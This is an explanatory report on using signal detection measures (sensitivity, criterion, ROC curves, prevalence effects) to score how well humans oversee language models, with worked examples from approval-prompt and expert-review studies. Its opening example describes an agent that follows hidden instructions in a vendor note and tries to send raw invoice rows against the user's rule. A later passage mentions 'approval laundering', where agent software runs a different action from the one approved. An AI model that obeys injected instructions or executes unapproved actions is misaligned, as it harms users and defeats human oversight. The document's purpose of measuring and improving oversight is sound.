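# Signal detection measures for scoring human overseers of language models

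## What is being scored when a person oversees a language model?

In human oversight of a language model, a person (the overseer) judges whether the model's outputs or actions are acceptable and objects to those that are not. To study this, researchers give the overseer a series of items, some of them bad, and record which ones the overseer catches. Signal detection theory is a statistical framework for scoring such judgments. It separately measures how well the overseer can tell bad work from good (sensitivity) and how much evidence the overseer wants before objecting (the criterion). A plain count of correct verdicts combines the two.

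In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent, meaning a language model that can operate tools such as email and file storage, to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the tool, the auditor is a legitimate recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A person then approves or denies the request. In the study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions like this one.

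Sending the file breaks the user's rule, so the right verdict is to deny the request. Four outcomes are possible across many such requests. The counts below come from the 20 volunteers who saw the plainest prompt, which gave only a short description of the action.

| | Overseer denies | Overseer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Request breaks the user's rule | Hit: 54 | Miss: 66 |
| Request is acceptable | False alarm: 10 | Correct rejection: 110 |

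The group caught 54 of 120 unsafe requests, a hit rate of 45%, and refused 10 of 120 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 8%. The other two cells, misses and correct rejections, follow from these counts because each row sums to 120. "Correct rejection" is an awkward name in this setting because it means approving a harmless request. The term comes from experiments in which people reported whether a signal was present, and here the person rejects the idea that something is wrong.

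Prevalence is the share of all items that are misbehavior, here 120 of 240, or 50%. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each use only one row of the table, so their formulas do not include prevalence. Prevalence can still change how people behave, and Hossain and colleagues, who chose the 50% figure for their experiment, warn that professional reviewers who rarely see violations may behave differently.

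Both rows are necessary because an overseer who denied every request would have a perfect hit rate but be useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the approval of legitimate requests alongside the approval of unsafe ones. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the same problem in memory research. A person who studies 25 faces and then says "yes, I saw it" to all 25 may have an excellent memory, or may have none and say yes to everything. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. An exercise that shows overseers only bad transcripts has the same defect.

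### Trials and flags in four kinds of oversight

In the approval task, each trial is one request and a flag is a denial, but the evidence needed to judge a request may lie outside it. Each group in the study's main comparison of interfaces judged 120 unsafe requests, 80 of which were recognizable as violations only in light of earlier steps. The people with the plainest prompt saw neither those steps nor the user's original rule, so many of their 66 misses may not have been lapses of attention. A hit rate therefore measures a person's performance with a particular interface. A different group of 20 volunteers, who saw the history, the rule and a statement of what the action would cause, made 91 hits and 17 false alarms.

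When a person reviews finished work, each trial is a larger item, such as a code change, a report or a completed task, and the person flags it by saying that it is defective. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an agent that sometimes left a silent defect, one that produced no visible failure. On the silent-defect tasks that came soon after a visible failure, participants resolved 13 of 35 defects. They may have noticed some defects without resolving them, so the figure may understate detection. With large items, researchers must also decide whether to score the whole item or its parts, a choice that approval prompts don't require. If an overseer objects to a sound paragraph in a report whose error is on another page, a researcher who scores whole reports records a hit, but one who scores paragraphs records a false alarm and a miss. Some studies avoid this problem by using small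 items. In the two online experiments of *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, participants validated information that an AI system had extracted, so each extracted item can serve as a trial and each rejection as a flag.

Sometimes the overseer cannot check an answer directly and has to judge an argument for it. Each trial then presents a question, a proposed answer and the argument for that answer, and the overseer flags the answer by refusing to accept it. The best-known version is debate, in which two models argue and a person judges. If the models defend rival answers and the judge must pick one, the task becomes what psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice, as distinct from a yes/no task, where one item appears at a time. When exactly one of the two answers is wrong on every trial, the judge cannot object to both or to neither, so the judge's choices cannot reveal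 a general readiness to object. They can still reveal other biases, such as a lean towards whichever model spoke last. The forum post *Can we trust the judge* proposes signal detection theory as a model of human judges in debate. Anyone who applies it will first have to establish which of the two tasks the judge is doing.

When an auditor reviews logs after the fact, one trial is one logged transcript or episode that the auditor opens, and a flag is a decision to escalate it. Misbehavior in a log that nobody opened is a sampling failure and shouldn't be used to measure how well the auditor detects misbehavior. A trial can also cover much more than one transcript. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor aggregate data over days or weeks for problems such as a gradual decline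 in a system's performance. Someone who reviews one weekly summary completes only 52 trials in a year, which is very little data for estimating both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

### Two distributions and a movable line

The theory assumes that evidence is noisy. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates this with an observer who hears what sounds like footsteps on a foggy night and has to judge whether somebody is there. The observer combines the sound, a faint outline and perhaps a trace of perfume into a single strength of evidence. That strength is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so it will be higher on some empty nights than on some nights when a person is present.

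An overseer is in the same position, because every request, answer or transcript arouses some degree of suspicion. If one could plot the suspicion that acceptable items arouse, most would fall towards the low end, with a tail of harmless items that look odd. Misbehaviors would form a second hump further up, overlapping the first, with a tail of bad items that look ordinary, such as report.csv. The overseer sets a threshold on this scale and objects to anything above it. Misbehaviors above the threshold are hits, misbehaviors below it are misses, and acceptable items above it are false alarms.

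The criterion is how suspicious an item must look before the overseer stops it. Lowering it catches more misbehavior but also stops more legitimate work, and raising it does the reverse. Sensitivity is the distance between two distributions, one of how suspicious misbehavior looks to the overseer and one of how suspicious legitimate work looks. While the distributions overlap, no criterion eliminates both kinds of error. Hits can rise and false alarms fall together only if sensitivity increases, which takes better evidence or a better-trained overseer. On this account, a miss happens because the item looked acceptable enough to that person at that moment, not because they guessed at random.

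Wixted uses two imaginary participants to show why the distinction matters. In a test with equal numbers of old and new faces, the first recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognize 16% of the new ones. The second recognizes 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognize 50% of the new ones. Their memories are about equally good, even though the first is right 84% of the time overall and the second 74%, because both sets of answers fit the same two humps, about two standard deviations apart. The first participant's line sits midway between the humps, and the second's sits at the peak of the hump for new faces. If the faces were agent requests, the second participant would be an overseer who tells bad requests from acceptable ones just as well as the first but objects far more readily.

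Real data are usually harder to interpret. In the approval study, hits rose from 54 to 91 and false alarms from 10 to 17 between the plainest prompt and the fullest interface. A lower line would raise both numbers, but so could a lower line combined with humps further apart. Distinguishing these two explanations requires the formulas for d′ and c, the standard measures of sensitivity and criterion.

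Much of the early mathematics came from radar research on how to tell the echo of an aircraft from random interference. By 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox had worked out the general theory. Psychologists had been developing the same idea in psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli. Wixted traces their work back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated the felt heaviness of a weight as a measurement with random error. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the idea to observers who see one item at a time and answer yes or no. Landy lists later uses that are closer to oversight, such as screening baggage for weapons and reading mammograms. In both, people look for rare targets, and a miss can be disastrous.

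### Oversight as error detection

Researchers have only recently extended signal detection theory from baggage screeners to people who check AI systems. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note that laws and ethical guidelines call for effective human oversight in high-risk settings. They argue that such oversight depends on reliable detection of errors, and propose signal detection theory as the way to study it. They use sensitivity to mean how well people can detect errors. Response bias, their term for what the criterion captures, is the tendency to report an error given the evidence a person perceives.

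An error here can be an inaccurate output or an unfair one. Inaccuracy is easier to score because a classification can simply be wrong. For unfairness, someone must first choose a standard, because without one a flag can't be counted as a hit or a false alarm. Once a standard is chosen, the same framework applies to both kinds of error, and the influences on sensitivity and response bias can be sorted into features of the task, the system and the person.

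The proposal is attractive because it shows why overseers fail. Suppose overseers in some company miss most of the misbehavior in front of them. If good and bad work look alike to them, telling them to be stricter will mostly produce false alarms. If they do see a difference but hesitate to object, better explanations of the model's work may not help, and they need different instructions or incentives. A hit rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related argument using two imaginary forensic analysts, each working with a different AI tool. It argues that evaluations based on accuracy, or on how often people agree with the AI, do not reveal whether a tool has changed how much evidence its user requires.

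Langer and colleagues require both detection and effective intervention from an overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains why detection does not guarantee effective intervention. It argues that an effective overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation, real power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Signal detection measures mainly concern knowledge, so an overseer with high sensitivity may still prevent nothing if, for example, the stop button is broken.

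The difference between detecting a problem and preventing harm depends on the task. At an approval prompt they are nearly the same, because denying an action is how the overseer stops it. Even there, the user's decision can fail to control what happens. Hossain and colleagues point to work on "approval laundering", in which the agent's software executes a different action from the one the user approved. In a log audit the difference is large, because an email may have gone out days before anyone flags it. If a study reports only harm prevented, readers therefore cannot tell whether its overseers missed the problem or noticed it but failed to stop it.

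Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained. An empirical test would put overseers to work for a set period and record whether they detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions accurately. Only the empirical test yields hits and false alarms to score, though Langer and colleagues concede that such tests are expensive and may not transfer from one setting to another.

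### Opposite conventions

Before comparing figures from two papers, a reader has to find out what each one treats as the signal. For Langer, Baum and Schlicker it is the error. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, cite their approach and then label the outcomes the other way round. They reanalyzed ten datasets in which people received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and for them a hit is following correct advice and a false alarm is following incorrect advice. Every cell of the earlier table changes its name:

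| Decision in the approval study | Count | Misbehavior as signal | Correct advice as signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe request, denied | 54 | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Unsafe request, approved | 66 | Miss | False alarm |
| Acceptable request, denied | 10 | False alarm | Miss |
| Acceptable request, approved | 110 | Correct rejection | Hit |

Relabeling changes the same 20 people's hit rate from 45% to 92% and their false-alarm rate from 8% to 55%. In the standard form of the theory, sensitivity is the same under either labeling, while the criterion keeps its size but changes sign. The word "conservative" therefore means nearly the opposite in the two conventions. Berger and colleagues use it for people who are slow to accept advice, but in the other convention it describes an overseer who is slow to object.

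Relabeling does not make the numbers fully comparable either. In the model of Berger and colleagues, the two rates apply only where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. In those cases, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time. Treating errors as the signal gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 66%, but these rates exclude every case in which the person and the AI initially made the same mistake.

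Other terms also cause confusion. If a researcher treats "this answer is correct" as the positive class, approving a wrong answer is a "false positive", although it is a miss for anyone looking for misbehavior. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate alone. The "unsafe approval rate" used by Hossain and colleagues is a miss rate.

From here on, misbehavior is the signal. A hit is a misbehavior that the overseer flags, a false alarm is an acceptable item that the overseer flags, and a positive criterion means the overseer is reluctant to flag items. Results from papers that use the opposite labels are converted to match.

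## How are sensitivity and criterion calculated?

Two formulas turn an overseer's hit rate, H, and false-alarm rate, F, into the standard measures of sensitivity and criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance, in standard deviations, between the overseer's average level of suspicion for misbehavior and for acceptable items. The criterion, c, is the distance between the overseer's threshold and the midpoint of those two averages.

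The function z converts a percentage into a point on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That percentage of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point. For example, the point with 84% of the area to its left is about one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) is about 1. Similarly, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Wixted notes that NORM.S.INV calculates z in Excel and qnorm does so in R.

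d′ uses z-scores because a bell curve is thick in the middle and thin at the ends, so ten percentage points cover different distances in different places. Going from 50% to 60% takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from 89% to 99% takes 1.1. Wixted's two imaginary participants both have a d′ of about 2, but subtracting their false-alarm rates from their hit rates without converting them to z-scores first gives 68 points for the one with no bias and only 48 for the one who readily says "yes".

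### Where the formulas come from

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, draw the two distributions with round numbers. In an oversight version of their example, suppose that acceptable items arouse an average suspicion of 0 and misbehaviors an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer objects to anything above 0.5.

The threshold lies 0.5 standard deviations above the average acceptable item, and 30.85% of acceptable items fall above it, which is the false-alarm rate, F. Because z is based on the area to the left, z(F) is −0.5, so the distance from the average acceptable item up to the threshold is −z(F). The threshold also lies 1.5 standard deviations below the average misbehavior, and 93.32% of misbehaviors fall above it, which is the hit rate, H. The distance from the threshold up to the average misbehavior is therefore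 z(H), or 1.5. Adding the two distances gives the full distance between the averages, d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 2.

The neutral point is at 1, midway between the peaks of the two curves, where they cross and an item is equally likely to have come from either. The overseer's threshold of 0.5 is half a standard deviation below the neutral point, so c is −0.5 and this overseer is somewhat quick to object. In general, the threshold is at −z(F) and the neutral point is at d′/2. Since d′ = z(H) − z(F), subtracting the neutral point from the threshold gives c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

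The derivation assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, a plain yes/no experiment cannot test either assumption, because one hit rate and one false-alarm rate are only enough to calculate d′ and c. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so researchers apply a small correction to the counts in those cases.

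An overseer whose threshold sits exactly at the midpoint judges 69% of items correctly with a d′ of 1, about 84% with a d′ of 2, and about 93% with a d′ of 3. An overseer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell bad work from good. Even with a large d′, an overseer can make very poor decisions if the threshold is badly placed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models rather than people acted as the overseers, mentions a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. Those rates would give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −1.3, so such an overseer discriminates fairly well but still refuses more than half of the acceptable work.

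Published values of c need checking before comparison because papers calculate c differently. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some omit the minus sign, which makes a positive value mean a readiness to object. Wixted's article contains both versions: the text gives a participant who readily says "yes" a c of −1, but the printed formula would give about +1. Landy measures c from the average of the noise distribution instead of from the midpoint. In his worked example, an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials has a d′ of 1.169 and a c of 0.385. Subtracting half of d′ converts that c to about −0.20, which indicates a slight readiness to say "yes" rather than the reluctance that 0.385 suggests.

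Older papers often report β instead of c. β is the height of the signal curve at the threshold divided by the height of the noise curve there, and its natural logarithm equals c multiplied by d′. Many methodologists now prefer c because β changes with sensitivity even when c does not.

### Four interfaces for the same decisions

In the approval study, were people with the fullest interface better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones than people with the plainest prompt, or just quicker to refuse?

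Hossain and colleagues assigned 20 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each person judged six unsafe and six acceptable office requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. Some requests came at the end of 12-step workflows. The 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, 240 with each interface.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. An "action-grounded" prompt added the exact arguments the agent would pass to its tool. The chronological log added the user's original instruction and a complete list of what the agent had done so far.

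The last interface, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, held the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequences. For the invoice request, it quoted the user's restriction at the top of the screen. Text directly above the decision buttons explained that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the pending action would send it to the approved auditor. The interface also highlighted the earlier steps that supported this explanation, so the volunteer could check them. It never labeled the request a violation, so the volunteer had to compare the consequence with the restriction.

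The table converts the researchers' approval counts into hits and false alarms. The values of d′ and c are this report's own calculations from the pooled counts, not figures from the study.

| Interface | Hits (of 120) | False alarms (of 120) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 54 | 10 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Action-grounded prompt | 68 | 12 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 81 | 15 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
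| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 91 | 17 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

For the conventional prompt, H is 45% and F is 8.3%, so z(H) is −0.126 and z(F) is −1.383. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives a d′ of 1.257, and averaging the two and reversing the sign gives a c of 0.754. In the two-distribution picture, the threshold lies 1.38 standard deviations above the average acceptable request, slightly beyond the average unsafe request at 1.26, which is why the group caught fewer than half of the violations.

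Both explanations are partly right. Sensitivity (d′) rose by about half a standard deviation from the plainest interface to the fullest, and the criterion (c) fell by slightly more. People with the ledger were more discerning and readier to object, but their c was still positive, meaning they leaned towards approval.

The effect of each change can be estimated separately. If the threshold had moved to the ledger group's level with no gain in discernment, the model predicts 69 hits and 17 false alarms. If discernment had improved but the threshold had stayed the same relative to acceptable requests, it predicts 78 hits and 10 false alarms. The ledger group made 91 hits, so attributing the whole rise in hits to better understanding would overstate how much the interface improved understanding.

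The criterion c can fall even when people refuse just as many acceptable requests as before. When misbehavior becomes easier to recognize, its distribution moves away from that of acceptable work, which raises the midpoint between the two. A threshold that hasn't moved is then lower relative to the midpoint, so c falls. In this study, the midpoint rose by 0.26 and the threshold dropped by 0.31, so only a little over half of the fall in c came from people demanding less evidence. A change in c is therefore best interpreted alongside the false-alarm rate.

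### How firm are these differences?

The estimates are rough because each interface had only 120 requests of each kind. If every decision is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in d′ from the plainest to the fullest interface is about zero to 1.06, and the interval for the fall in c is about 0.30 to 0.84. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in criterion than for a change in sensitivity. Both intervals are too narrow, because each volunteer made 12 decisions and some people are more suspicious than others. The seven extra false alarms out of 120 could also be due to chance.

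Hossain and colleagues care most about the comparison between the ledger and the log, since the two interfaces present the same facts in different arrangements. After allowing for differences between volunteers and between scenarios, they estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For legitimate requests, they estimate that the ledger reduced approvals by 1.7 points, with an interval from a reduction of 10.9 points to an increase of 7.5. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

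The evidence that arranging the facts helped is therefore weak, despite the gap of 0.17 in d′ between the log and the ledger. Giving people the facts seems to have mattered more. Compared with the conventional prompt, people made 37 fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger and 27 fewer with the log.

Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling people's counts only when they have similar sensitivity and similar response biases. If their biases differ, the pooled d′ usually understates how well each person can discriminate. For instance, averaging the rates of Wixted's two participants gives a hit rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, which yield a d′ of about 1.8, although each participant has a d′ of about 2. Pooling was hard to avoid in the approval study, because a person who sees six unsafe requests can have only seven possible hit rates, including 0 and 1.

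A single false-alarm rate can be used for several kinds of misbehavior if overseers see them mixed together and cannot sort them in advance. Landy explains that an observer who sees only noisy evidence cannot apply a separate threshold to each signal strength. In the approval study, people with the ledger caught 33 of 40 violations that were visible in the request itself and 58 of 80 that depended on earlier steps. Using the same false-alarm rate for both kinds gives a d′ of about 2.0 for the visible violations and 1.7 for the others. For people with the log, the figures are about 1.8 and 1.5. In these small samples, the ledger group did slightly better on both kinds, and violations that depended on earlier steps were harder to spot in both groups.

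### The ROC curve

Each group used whatever threshold came naturally, so each interface produced one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. If the volunteers had been stricter or more lenient, both rates would have changed. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every pair of rates that an overseer could produce by moving the threshold while the evidence stays the same. The false-alarm rate is on the horizontal axis and the hit rate is on the vertical axis.

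An overseer who never objects is at the bottom left corner, with no hits and no false alarms. One who always objects is at the top right. Between the corners, an overseer who cannot tell bad work from good falls on the straight diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false alarm rate. Greater sensitivity, measured by d′, bends the curve further towards the top left. An overseer's criterion determines their position on the curve set by their d′.

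The equal-width model predicts the following hit rates for the groups with the plainest and fullest interfaces, if each group had kept to a given false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, conventional prompt | Hit rate, Cumulative Consent Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 55% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 20% | 66% | 82% |
| 40% | 84% | 94% |

Only one point on each curve was observed; the rest are the model's predictions. But the table shows the practical trade-off more clearly than d′ does. To match the ledger group's observed hit rate of 76%, people using the conventional prompt would have had to refuse about 29% of legitimate requests, compared with 14% for the ledger group.

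Joining the four groups' observed points would not produce an ROC curve, because the groups saw different evidence and their points therefore lie on different curves.

### Several points from one group of overseers

Researchers can observe more of the curve in two ways. They can ask the same people to repeat the task under different instructions, as in Wixted's example of telling participants to be liberal, neutral and then conservative. Or they can replace the yes/no question with a graded one, which takes less time.

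Suppose overseers rate each item from 1, "certainly wrong", to 5, "certainly fine". A researcher can count only the 1s as flags and calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Counting both 1s and 2s as flags gives a second pair of rates, each at least as high as before. Moving the cut to 3 and then to 4 gives two more pairs. Counting every rating as a flag puts any overseer at the top right corner of the plot, where both rates are 1, so that point is uninformative. Five ratings therefore give four useful points, and in general there is one fewer point than ratings.

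The researcher makes these cuts after the experiment, so a c calculated from one of them describes the cut and does not measure how much evidence the raters would have wanted before stopping something.

### The area under the curve

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, condenses the curve into one number. It is 0.5 for an overseer who cannot discriminate and 1 for a perfect one. If the two distributions are normal and equally wide, d′ determines it:

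AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

The function Φ (phi) is the inverse of z. It converts a position on the bell curve back into the share of the area to its left. For the four approval interfaces, in order, the formula gives 0.81, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90.

The square root of two arises because the AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen misbehavior looks more suspicious to the overseer than a randomly chosen acceptable item. On average, the misbehavior's level of suspicion is higher by d′. The two levels are independent and each has a variance of 1, so their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The misbehavior looks more suspicious whenever its level minus the acceptable item's is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2).

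This lets us compare people who did different tasks. If a judge in a debate always faces one right and one wrong answer and has no preference for either side, the judge's percentage of correct choices estimates the same quantity as the AUC. A judge who chooses correctly 79% of the time discriminates about as well as someone with a d′ of 1.14 in a yes/no task. The comparison is only approximate because people in forced-choice experiments often favor one position, as Landy reports.

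### Experts checking planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a study that lets us compare the formula with an AUC from graded ratings. EduPanel is a system of three language-model agents that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The study tested whether human experts would notice when its scores were wrong.

Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the system's scores. Then they saw each score with the system's reasons and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. They knew the system could make mistakes, but did not know that the researchers had replaced some of its scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. After discarding doubtful cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores within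 one point of a reference score.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. The formulas give a d′ of about 1.13, a c of about 0.72 and an AUC of about 0.79. Dong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77 from the full set of ratings, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.80.

The agreement is close, and there is a likely reason for the small gap. The usual way to find the area from ratings is to join the observed points with straight lines, and these cut across the bulge of a smooth curve. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the method tends to underestimate sensitivity. The following points illustrate how much it might matter:

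| Ratings counted as a flag | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% | Invented |
| 1 or 2 | 44% | 10% | Dong and colleagues |
| 1 to 3 | 76% | 33% | Invented |
| 1 to 4 | 95% | 70% | Invented |

The invented rows follow the curve for a d′ of 1.13, and their false-alarm rates fit the experts' reported average agreement of 3.85 with correct scores. Joining all four points and the two corners with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77. Using only the reported point would give 0.67, a good reason not to estimate an AUC this way from a single yes/no cut.

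Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts flagged 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. With the shared false-alarm rate of 10%, those catch rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4. The overall d′ therefore depends on which errors the researchers planted, and the same experts would have scored considerably higher in a study with mostly four-point errors.

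The experts also caught 51% of the scores that were too generous but only 40% of those that were too harsh. They may have been better at recognizing undeserved praise, or they may have been more suspicious of high scores in general. The second explanation is possible because they could see whether the system had given a 5 or a 1, even though they could not see the size of an error. Distinguishing the two explanations would require separate false-alarm rates for correct high scores and correct low ones.

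The study also measured whether experts changed their own scores after seeing the system's. A revision is not equivalent to a flag, because an expert who spots a bad score can respond correctly by keeping their original score. Experts revised 21% of their ratings where the system's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so treating revisions as flags would wrongly give a d′ of only 0.15.

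## Why does raw accuracy mislead when misbehavior is rare?

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. An overseer can be right by flagging a misbehavior or by passing an acceptable item, so accuracy combines the hit rate, H, with the share of acceptable items that the overseer passes, 1 − F. Prevalence, p, sets the weights:

Accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

If 1% of items are misbehavior, the hit rate has only 1% of the weight in raw accuracy. An overseer who approves everything without reading it catches no misbehavior but is right 99% of the time. Catching all of it, with no false alarms, would raise accuracy by only one percentage point, and a rise of about one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would cancel that gain.

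Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind your prevalence!* that accuracy changes linearly with prevalence, from 1 − F when no items are misbehavior to H when all of them are. Accuracy therefore stays constant only if H equals 1 − F. In their invented chemistry example, a model does worse on both positive and negative compounds in a second test set, yet its accuracy rises because 90% of the second set is positive, compared with 60% of the first.

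### The approval interfaces at 1% prevalence

Half of the requests in the approval study broke the user's rule, so both rates had equal weight. Hossain and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 68.3% with the conventional prompt to 80.8% with the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Suppose instead that each group had judged 10,000 requests, of which 100 were violations, and that its hit rate and false-alarm rate had stayed the same:

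| Interface | Violations caught (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45 | 825 | 68.3% | 91.2% |
| Action-grounded prompt | 57 | 990 | 73.3% | 89.7% |
| Chronological log | 68 | 1,238 | 77.5% | 87.3% |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 76 | 1,403 | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| No review, approve everything | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 99.0% |

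The ranking of the four interfaces reverses. With the ledger, people catch 31 more violations than with the conventional prompt, but they also refuse 578 more harmless requests. Accuracy counts each of those refusals as heavily as a missed violation.

In the original counts for 120 requests of each kind, the ledger group made 37 more hits and 7 more false alarms than the conventional group. If p is the prevalence of misbehavior, the two interfaces tie in accuracy when 37p = 7(1 − p), which gives a prevalence of 7/44, or about 16%. The ledger group is more accurate above that prevalence, and the conventional group is more accurate below it.

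The last row of the table matters more than the order of the other four. An overseer is more accurate than someone who approves everything only if more than half of the overseer's flags are right. For the conventional and ledger groups, that requires a prevalence of about 16%. At 1%, no group comes near the 99% that a person could score by clicking "approve" without looking. The conventional prompt scores higher than the other interfaces because its users objected least, which is not a good reason to recommend it.

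The calculation assumes that neither rate changes when violations become rare, so it shows only how the mix of items affects the score. However, Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare.

At 1% prevalence, the difference in accuracy depends almost entirely on the difference between the two false-alarm rates, 8.3% and 14.2%. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in false-alarm rates runs from about −2 to +14 percentage points. This interval includes zero, so the reversal could be due to chance, but the difference in hit rates is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

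### The threshold that accuracy favors

How readily should an overseer object when misbehavior is rare? Landy derives the answer for an ideal observer who knows the prevalence and the cost of each error. Such an observer flags an item when the evidence for misbehavior, expressed as a ratio, exceeds

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor is the odds that an item is acceptable before anyone looks at it. At 1% prevalence those odds are 99 to 1, so the evidence of misbehavior must be strong to outweigh them. The second factor adjusts for how much is lost by an error, which is the difference in value between the right and wrong verdicts on that kind of item.

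In the equal-width model, the natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′. Measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, the best threshold, c*, is therefore

c* = ln β / d′

For an overseer with the ledger group's d′ of 1.77, the model gives these results at 1% prevalence:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 2.59 | 4% | 0.03% |
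| 10 | 9.9 | 1.29 | 34% | 1.5% |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 81% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | −1.30 | 99% | 66% |

Maximizing accuracy means treating the two errors as equally harmful, so the first row describes the most accurate overseer possible at this level of sensitivity. In 10,000 requests, that person would catch about 4 of the 100 violations and refuse two or three harmless requests. Their accuracy would be 99.02%, barely above the 99% they would get by approving everything. The person in the third row catches 81 violations and is only 81% accurate, but is the better overseer if letting a violation through does 99 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate request.

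The problem is worse when sensitivity is low. An overseer with the conventional group's d′ of 1.26 would catch about one violation in 800 at the threshold that maximizes accuracy. To catch half of them at the most accurate threshold, an overseer would need a d′ of about 3.

In Landy's example, baggage screeners rarely see a weapon, which is a reason to let a doubtful bag through. But missing a weapon can lead to a hijacking, while a false alarm leads only to a more careful search and an annoyed passenger, which is a reason to search the bag. An oversight study that reports accuracy counts these two errors as equally bad.

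We can also use the formula to work out how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify the threshold people actually used. The ledger group's c of 0.19 corresponds to a β of about 1.4, which would be the right threshold at 1% prevalence if a miss were about 71 times as bad as a false alarm. This doesn't mean that the volunteers weighed the errors that way, since half of the requests they judged were violations.

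### What a flag is worth to the person who receives it

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged items that really are misbehavior:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

In the study, about 84% of refusals were justified with both the conventional prompt and the ledger. If misbehavior occurred in only 1% of requests, and hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, that figure would fall to about 5% for both. Out of 10,000 requests, the conventional group would refuse 870, 45 of them correctly, and the ledger group would refuse 1,478, 76 of them correctly.

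Someone has to deal with each of these flags, whether it is the user who wanted the invoices sent or a security team that investigates refused requests. They will see about 18 harmless requests for every real violation. A team that treated each flag as proof of wrongdoing would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. A user who learned to override refusals would nearly always be right to do so, but would also override the rare refusal that blocked a real violation.

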